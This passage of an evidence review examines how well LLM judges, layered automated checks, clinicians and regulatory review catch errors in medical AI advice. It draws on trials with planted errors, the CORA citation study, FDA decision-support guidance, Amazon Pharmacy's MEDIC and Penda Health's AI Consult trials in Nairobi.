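Asking a model whether anything is missing barely helps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for an AI evaluation company, tested this on notes of medical consultations. The researchers made flawed copies of complete notes, removing one fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of an AI judge scored the notes against the transcript. The judges ranked the flawed copy below the complete note 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when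 one was missing, where 50% is chance.

In practice, a hospital has no complete copy to compare a note with. Without that comparison, one of the better designs flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones. Asking the judge eight times instead of once made little difference, as did rewording the question.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaced one vague question with many specific ones. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones. Doing it all in one long call flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Fox and colleagues set both thresholds after seeing the results, so these figures may somewhat overstate performance, and even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete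 notes. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. The list also has to be selective. A crude version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes everything that was said.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the hard part. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's records would reach the doctor's summary of the stay. For a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to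 judge importance.

More than four in ten of the candidates were therefore false alarms. The study didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because the clinicians reviewed only what it had flagged. Learning from past summaries is also risky, because if doctors habitually leave something out, the model will learn that it doesn't belong in a summary.

The number of omissions found also depends on the judge. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge the same medical answers, and the models found different numbers of omissions. Their agreement was barely above chance (average kappa 0.118) even on whether an answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeing a doctor, or getting tests or a specialist. This mostly means that some of the judges were unreliable, rather than usefully independent, since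 one decided that nearly every answer recommended both home care and a visit.

Notes and summaries at least have a source that contains the missing fact. A doctor's question contains no list of what the advice should include, so a checker needs to get one from elsewhere:

- An executable guideline can derive the list. The ostravacin rule already includes the potassium test, so a program can look for it in the reply. The list will have gaps wherever the rules or the extracted facts do, as happened with the system that Gupta and colleagues built from NICE guidance.
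- Clinicians can write a checklist. NOHARM's lists are detailed enough to catch omissions, but three physicians had to rate every action for each case. That is feasible for common problems and impossible for each new question.
- A second model can answer the question without seeing the first answer, and a program can compare the two. This needs no preparation and works on any question, but it finds only what the second model thought to include. The councils give it some support, because their management plans were usually more complete than their members' plans.

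### What each extra check costs

Adding checks can catch more errors, but it also produces more false alarms. A check that passes 99% of correct claims will flag at least one claim in 6.8% of entirely correct seven-claim answers, and two such checks with independent false alarms will do so in 13.1%. At 96%, the rate Vladika and colleagues measured on their tuning questions, the shares are 24.9% and 43.5%. Requiring both checks to agree before raising a flag would reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss any error that either check missed, so adding the second check could not catch more errors.

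A false alarm does more damage when the system rewrites the answer without asking anyone. In the tumour-board cases, rewriting made 17% of the true claims that had been wrongly flagged false. Repeated rounds of checking and revision can also lower accuracy. When Jin and colleagues had their image models answer, check and revise five times, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the set of questions, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong ended up wrong and approved, and at most 5.9% were corrected. With MirageCheck, a better check, in the loop, the drop was avoided and accuracy finished at 41.3%, about where it started.

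Extra checks also take time and money. An ophthalmology council needs nine model calls instead of one, and the chair can't start until the reviews are finished. Lin and colleagues' omission detector took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary. That delay is easy to accept for a discharge summary, which a doctor may not read for hours, but harder to accept in an emergency department.

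Finally, no number of checks will catch an error in a source they all share. If the pharmacists had written "below 20" for "below 30" in their rule, the model, the verifier and the final reviewer would all consult the faulty rule and approve the full dose. If a share $s$ of the wrong claims comes from the common source, the error rate after $k$ independent checks is

$$e\,\big[s + (1-s)\, m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k\big],$$

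which never falls below $es$. With 2% of claims wrong and a tenth of those errors in the source, 1.4% of answers will contain an error however many checks the system runs.

Sources that people treat as correct can contain many mistakes. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' notes from two public collections as their answer key. Their audit found an average of 7 to 11 material discrepancies between each note and the transcript of its consultation, so they built a new key from the transcripts.

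## Whether clinicians catch the errors that remain

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a professional, usually a doctor, who has to catch any errors that the sources, rules and verifiers miss. It makes sense to rely on a doctor for this because a doctor can examine the patient and ask her questions. If the record of the woman in the ostravacin example doesn't list her heart drug, no program will find it there, but a doctor who asks what tablets she takes will probably learn about it. A doctor should therefore be less likely than a second model to miss the same errors as the software.

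Doctors also learn to work with fallible evidence, such as test results that don't fit the patient. They answer for the outcome, and with their licence at stake they have a strong reason to look up a doubtful dose. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI".

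The policy also accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how an AI system reached its recommendation, so they have to judge the answer without that explanation. Ashoo divides this into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the information claimed, then that the answer interprets them properly, and then that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. Opening a reference is quick, but judging the conclusion can take as long as answering the question without AI, and a busy doctor may not have that time.

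### Good advice that doctors left out

In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues tested 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, on the same consultations they used to compare AI systems. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI tools, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including clinical AI products. The order varied between physicians. The automated grader scored all 606 plans the same way it had scored the AI systems.

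Plans scored modestly higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm without it. Doctors with AI scored below the leading models working alone. One reason is that they used it sparingly. Some never opened the chat window, and in cases where doctors used AI, they averaged 1.8 exchanges. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger than the gap between the arms, but doctors chose whether to use it, so differences between doctors or cases could explain part of that larger gap.

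Another possible reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that doctors left appropriate actions out of their plans even after GPT-5.4 had suggested them. This happened in many of the 222 cases that Wu and colleagues examined. Doctors also included appropriate actions that the model had missed. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the model's advice. This supports the idea that doctors and models make different mistakes. However, the combined plan is a calculation, and it involves no checking because it accepts every suggestion.

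The strict grader may have exaggerated the doctors' omissions, since a doctor may give counselling or arrange follow-up without writing it down, although the instructions did ask for complete plans. Wu and colleagues recruited the doctors through social media and hospital mailing lists, and the cases were rarely urgent, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward. Three of the researchers consult for Google or its AI lab, Google DeepMind, although the assistant in the study came from OpenAI.

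Earlier trials had similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model alone. These studies mainly measure how well doctors use advice that is usually good. Researchers would have to give doctors bad advice to find out whether they catch it.

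### Planted errors

The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. As NEJM Clinician describes it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious clinical errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Ashoo reports that the group with error-free advice scored 90% and the group with flawed advice scored 76%.

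The 14-point gap is large, but it combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. The comparison group's advice was flawless, which may have raised its score above what those doctors would have managed alone. But some doctors never consulted ChatGPT, so it could not have misled them. If only the 70% who consulted it were affected, the gap among them was about 20 points. The trial also shows that a 20-hour course is not enough protection. Ashoo's account implies that training is useless, but the trial doesn't show this, because every participant had taken the course.

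Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians were no better at spotting the errors with more serious consequences.

That would make them a much weaker check than the automated one by Vladika and colleagues, which caught about half of the wrong claims on new questions. In the earlier example of seven-claim answers, a reader who detected and corrected 15.8% of the errors would reduce the share of answers with an error only from 13.2% to 11.2%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of error, and senior doctors may do much better. But a hospital that asks its most junior staff to review AI drafts should not assume they will find most of the mistakes.

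Not every study finds that doctors follow wrong advice so readily. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without help from an AI model. They adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. The rate is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 readings. The harmful adoptions amount to about one in ten of those errors, which is still a good result. A likely explanation is that a pathologist can compare the AI's answer directly with the tissue on screen, whereas a doctor reading advice about an unfamiliar drug often has nothing to compare it with.

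### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations are meant to let doctors check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use citations. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, repeats the search if the results look insufficient, and shows the passages it used alongside its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, had to mark whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

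The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they did not simply defer to the system. But that rate varied sharply depending on how they had judged the citations.

| Situation | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
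|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, doctors were excellent at catching the error. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think the usual problem is a passage about the right disease or drug that doesn't contain the evidence needed to establish the answer. Such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified.

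With only 23 cases, the plausible range for the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors marked the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already doubted their own choice may have been more inclined both to see support in a passage and to switch. The sharp drop is therefore strong evidence of an association, but weaker evidence that the citations caused doctors to switch. A causal role is plausible because, in a study Chanda and colleagues cite, citations increased trust in AI answers even when the researchers picked them at random, although the participants weren't experts.

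The doctors in this study also had advantages they often lack in practice. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they had to look at every source. The platform highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so an impressive title could not sway the doctors.

On balance, CORA still helped. Doctors adopted its advice in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. If those rates held, doctors would gain from the system until cases where only the doctor was right became about 1.8 times as common as cases where only CORA was right. In this study, only CORA was right in 171 cases and only the doctor in 48. The balance could be worse for a specialist using a weak model. This comparison also counts every error equally, and giving up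 one correct diagnosis of melanoma could outweigh correcting many answers about rosacea.

### Questions outside the doctor's own field

Doctors are best placed to catch an error in a field they know, but they often use AI for questions outside it. In *OpenEvidence*, an article for Swiss doctors, Jeannot (2026) describes a study by Patel and colleagues, published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. The study covers 271 million questions that more than 950,000 American clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that time, monthly users grew from 355 to more than 703,000, and about 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

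Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of physicians' questions were outside their own field. This is partly to be expected, since people look up what they don't know, and the same is presumably true when they use UpToDate or a textbook. But nobody reviews a newly written AI answer before the doctor reads it, and a doctor from another field may know too little to spot its errors. A dermatologist who asks about ostravacin may not know to lower the dose for failing kidneys or to test the patient's potassium.

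About 33.1% of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The next test can expose a wrong diagnosis, although sometimes too late, whereas a wrong dose can reach the patient within the hour, and if she gets worse, her doctor may blame the illness. Jeannot adds that most published evaluations deal with diagnosis and exam questions, so the reliability of these tools on treatment remains largely unknown. This overstates the gap a little, because NOHARM scores whole management plans, but such tests are still a minority.

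The study describes how clinicians use the product. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, whether doctors checked them, or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These ties matter less for counts of questions than they would for claims about quality, but the company still benefits from evidence of rapid growth.

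Early-career doctors are among the heaviest users. An editorial published with the study raises the question of whether ready-made summaries help them learn or replace the effort through which they develop clinical judgment. If the summaries replace that effort, these doctors could be less able to check the AI tools of the future.

### A legal exemption that depends on review

American law gives the doctor's review a formal role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that helps professionals make clinical decisions, provided it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains them. The agency issued it on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. To qualify, the software:

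1. must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical studies or guidelines;
3. must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and not direct it; and
4. must enable the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

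The fourth criterion matters most here. The FDA recommends that a product meet it by describing in plain language how it works, which data it draws on and how its makers validated it. The product should also identify its sources, including the version or date of a guideline, put the information that matters most to the decision first, and alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. In the ostravacin example, a warning that the record contains no current drug list would help with one of the hardest errors by prompting the doctor to ask about other medicines.

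The guidance defines automation bias much as researchers do, as both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It says that the bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack from ordinary test results can be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, an example the FDA gives, cannot.

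Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That criticism is fair, but there is better evidence for the concern than the guidance cites. In the recent trials, doctors followed wrong advice even in written cases with no patient waiting, so urgency is not the only source of danger.

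The January revisions also loosened the rules on single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, Cooley explains, software had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor who sees only one recommendation has no alternative on the screen to prompt a second thought, so the explanation beside it matters more.

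At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a product built on a language model may also meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its advice. When asked what usability testing would demonstrate this, he said that the FDA has no specific recommendations but may request such information if it doubts that a product qualifies.

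The criterion therefore concerns whether a doctor *can* review the advice, and a company doesn't have to show how often doctors who review it catch an error. CORA seems to satisfy much of the criterion's intent, since it showed doctors the passages behind each answer and gave them time to read them. Yet in most of the cases where doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one, CORA had shown them those passages. A company could test this fairly cheaply by planting errors in its product's answers and counting how many its intended users notice.

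The rules for software that does count as a device are also under discussion. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency's discussion paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, supports that approach but insists that it should not extend to software outside the legal definition of a device. Provider groups want manufacturers to bear more of the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups believe the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. If regulators agree, they will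 depart from the medical boards' 2024 position, at least for devices.

### Making review easier or compulsory

If doctors miss errors because every answer looks equally trustworthy, a system can direct their attention to the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all with training in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

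Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging evidence that an automated check can help doctors check answers, though the true benefit could be small. The trial cannot separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light because doctors saw them together. Models often share mistakes, so the three raters will sometimes all approve a wrong answer. A doctor who sees a green light beside that answer may then trust it more, as CORA's users seem to have done with supportive citations.

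Links from each claim to its source make the first of Ashoo's three steps much quicker. They help less with the other two, in which the doctor interprets the evidence and applies it to the patient. Adams and colleagues found that such links greatly increase doctors' trust, so the links need to be accurate. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn when a search found little, and distinguish a source that establishes the answer from one that is only on the same topic. Both suggestions depend on a verifier that can make that distinction, and the verifiers described earlier often can't. Better explanations may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

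A stricter design requires some form of review. CORA's users could not continue until they had judged every passage, and they still gave up right answers when a passage seemed supportive. There was no comparison group that skipped this step, so whether it prevented other mistakes is unknown. A system can also require doctors to record their own view before it shows the AI's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though neither made doctors with AI clearly better than AI alone. Having doctors record their own view first still has a practical advantage, because it makes any disagreement with the system visible.

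Another option is to have a second person approve the answer before the asker sees it. Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, is designed to have a supervisor approve its answers. In a hospital, a kidney specialist or pharmacist could approve the dose of ostravacin before the reply reached the dermatologist who asked. This addresses the problem of questions outside the asker's field, but the other problems remain, since a supervisor reads the same fluent text with the same citations and usually knows less about the patient than the doctor who asked.

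Approving every answer would also take a lot of work. The 271 million questions in the OpenEvidence study average about nine million a month. Reviewing the answers at two minutes each would take nearly 1,900 people working full-time, and because use has grown quickly, it would take many more now. Two minutes may only allow a quick reading. Wu and colleagues argue that case-by-case human oversight cannot keep up with the volume of AI advice, and they expect clinicians to move towards auditing systems instead of reading every output.

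A hospital could require a supervisor's approval only for answers about high-risk drugs or answers that score poorly on an automated check. It would then need to know whether supervisors were catching errors. It cannot tell from the approval rate alone, because a supervisor who approves 95% of answers may be seeing very good answers or reading them too quickly. The hospital could find out by adding answers with known errors to the queue and removing them before they reached anyone treating a patient.

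## Whether patients have come to less harm

By planting known errors, a hospital could measure how many its supervisors catch, but not whether its patients are safer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who commented on the dispute over product comparisons, told Spichak that "we have insufficient evidence" to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. In her view, a benchmark confirms that a model does well in a controlled environment. Gilles Frydman, who founded one of the earliest patient communities, calls anything in medicine that doesn't connect directly with patient care a distraction or worse.

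Adam Rodman, of the NOHARM team, replies that OpenEvidence and UpToDate are reference material, and doubts that anyone expects reference material to affect outcomes. That is reasonable for a tool used to look up a dose, but advocates of curated sources and extra checks usually claim that these make care safer, and that claim needs evidence from patient outcomes.

### From unsupported statement to injury

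Studies of these systems count very different things. The table orders them by their distance from harm.

| What researchers count | Example | Why it may not lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Claims about heart disease that their quotations didn't fully support | The statement may be true or unimportant |
| Wrong answers | Answers to neurology questions that specialists marked wrong | The doctor may not act on the answer |
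| Wrong plans | Plans in NOHARM that omit a necessary test | A colleague or the patient may notice |
| Near misses | Wrong drug instructions that a pharmacist sends back | Someone has already caught the error |
| Injuries | Deaths or hospital admissions that better care would have prevented | The harm has happened |

Reducing unsupported statements does not necessarily reduce harm to patients. Suppose doctors ask a hospital's system about ostravacin, the invented antibiotic, for 1,000 patients a year, and 200 of the answers contain an unsupported statement. Most of these statements are background remarks, such as "nausea is rare", but ten are wrong doses, which the hospital's pharmacist catches. Five of the 1,000 patients also take the heart drug that is dangerous with ostravacin, but their records don't list it, and all five are injured. The hospital then adds a verifier that cuts the number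 of answers with an unsupported statement by 75%, to 50, and removes all ten wrong doses. The same five patients are still injured, because the verifier checks only the statements in an answer, and no answer mentioned the heart drug.

A check can also prevent serious harm while barely changing the number of unsupported statements, as it would if it stopped one fatal overdose a year.

### What researchers have measured so far

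Most studies have not tested these systems in patient care. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, mapped 157 studies of medical systems that retrieve evidence before answering. Of these, 140 (89.2%) tested the system only offline, on stored questions or cases. The other 17 (10.8%) used it in a clinical workflow or something close to one. Two of those 17 were prospective clinical studies, and three followed a system in routine use.

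Only 41 studies (26.1%) tested even the first step in the table, whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers, though providing that support is the main purpose of retrieval. Twenty-two (14%) did so for individual claims, sentences or citations. Forty-five studies (28.7%) included a formal safety assessment, and about half of those relied mainly on a harm or risk rating in a scoring guide.

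Zhao and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so their counts describe what researchers measured, not how well they measured it. The map also leaves out systems that don't retrieve evidence for each question, such as the Kenyan one described below.

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, did grade quality. Their systematic review covers 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. They rated 11 as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. Common weaknesses were small test sets, a lack of clinical validation and poor comparison with established benchmarks. The review gives these ranges for how far each method reduces hallucinations:

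| Method | Reported reduction |
|---|---|
| Human review | 85–95% |
| Retrieval | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs | 25–45% |
| Models checking their own answers | 20–35% |
| Specialised training | 15–25% |

These ranges are too weak a basis for choosing between methods. The studies defined and measured hallucination differently, so Basu and Huynh could not pool the results. Seven of the 44 studies are systematic reviews, which may count some of the same experiments again. The German guideline benchmark, published later, showed a reduction of about 90% from retrieval alone, far outside the review's range.

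The figure for human review is the hardest to accept, because the junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of hallucinations. An expert assigned only to find errors may well catch most of them, but finding errors is not the main task of a busy doctor reading an answer. All five ranges describe hallucinations, so they don't show what happened in the rows further down the first table.

### Near misses at Amazon Pharmacy

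The closest test of curated evidence in daily use comes from Amazon Pharmacy, where a technician retypes each prescription as a plain instruction for the patient and a pharmacist checks it before the medicine goes out. An error such as typing "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate capsules could kill someone. The pharmacy records a near miss when the pharmacist spots an error and sends the instruction back.

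Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that drafts the instruction for the technician in three stages:

1. Hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge clean up abbreviations and typing errors.
2. A small language model picks out the parts of the instruction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Specialists labelled 1,000 real instructions to train it, and the team generated 10,000 artificial ones from those.
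3. A program assembles the parts into a sentence and compares them with a drug catalogue, which combines two public American databases with Amazon's own expert-curated records.

The program withholds its suggestion if the parts the model extracts conflict with the catalogue, for example if it extracts "apply" for a tablet. It also withholds the suggestion if the frequency is missing or the model finds two different doses. Pharmacists helped write these guardrails. The model never composes free text, which removes most opportunities for it to invent something.

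Before using MEDIC live, the team tested it on 1,200 past prescriptions. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC, even with ten examples in its instructions. One of Claude 2.1's errors added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could be lethal. According to Stanford University (2025), standard language models also at first did worse than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used. Current models would probably do much better.

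MEDIC was also compared with a model trained on 1.5 million past instructions, which produced 1.51 times as many potential near misses overall. But in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC offered a suggestion, the other model produced 0.58 times as many. MEDIC's overall advantage came from its guardrails, which withheld suggestions in the remaining 20% of cases, where the other model answered with misleadingly high confidence. Technicians have to write the instructions for those cases without help, and the comparison doesn't count the mistakes they would make.

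In live use, near misses involving instructions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous system, which combined rules and machine learning. Technicians also accepted more of the suggestions and edited them less. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the pharmacy could explain part of the fall. The team replaced the whole system at once, so the study can't separate the effects of the catalogue, the guardrails and the model.

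Near misses are also an imperfect measure because they are recorded only if the pharmacist notices the error. If technicians make 100 errors and the pharmacist catches 90, ten reach patients. Suppose a new system cuts the errors to 75, but the pharmacist comes to trust it and catches only 80% of them. Recorded near misses then fall by a third, from 90 to 60, while the errors that reach patients rise from ten to 15. Nothing suggests that this happened at Amazon, and fewer errors are the more likely explanation for the drop in near misses. But the study did not measure the errors that reached patients or what happened to those patients. Pais and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of medication errors cause harm, so even a real fall in errors would prevent far fewer injuries than errors.

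### A safety check in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see patients on their own. When an officer finishes a section of a patient's record, Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer always makes the final decision.

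AI Consult's instructions contain a summary of relevant guidelines, details of Penda's own protocols and examples of each colour, but it doesn't search for passages or give citations. A study of it is therefore mainly a test of a general-purpose model as a reviewer, with light grounding.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinical officers in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The results below are from after the first month, when officers were still getting used to it.

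| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. This implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The definition of error was probably broad, since these rates are high and the raters' categories included missing advice to the patient. The raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They saw only the records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

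The benefit depended on people acting on the warnings. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Officers with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as among officers who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then coached its staff, appointed champions in each clinic, told officers how they compared with their peers, and made the software faster and more reliable. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

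Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, though only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Such reports can also be a poor guide to quality. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they were satisfied to leave with a prescription.

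Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them in the AI group, and each group had one death. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This happened early in the study, when warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died. The tool had flagged that case too, but it was running only for comparison and staff could not see its warnings. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice created a new danger. In three cases it failed to suggest something safer, including one in which a pregnant woman received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester.

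OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are authors. A more independent trial followed almost immediately.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

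The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Researchers called patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. Adjusting for this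 is right, but the evidence of benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then isn't statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The records were more favourable to the tool, as they had been in the first study. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. But the specific decisions the team examined, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure, did not clearly improve.

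Several things could explain why better plans on paper did not lead to clearly fewer failures. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Many common illnesses also clear up whatever the clinician does, and this time Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Officers also seem to have responded poorly to warnings that were mostly sound. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4%.

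The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably been using the tool until then. Korom and colleagues had found that officers learned from the tool's warnings and began to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. Any such learning in the comparison group would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

An average can also hide individual patients who benefited. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and says she would otherwise have sent him home. Her account is believable, and the tool may have helped the child a great deal. But a single case can't show whether the tool helps more patients in this way than it puts at risk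 through poor advice or distracting alerts, which is why a trial compares whole groups.

### Which tests involved grounding

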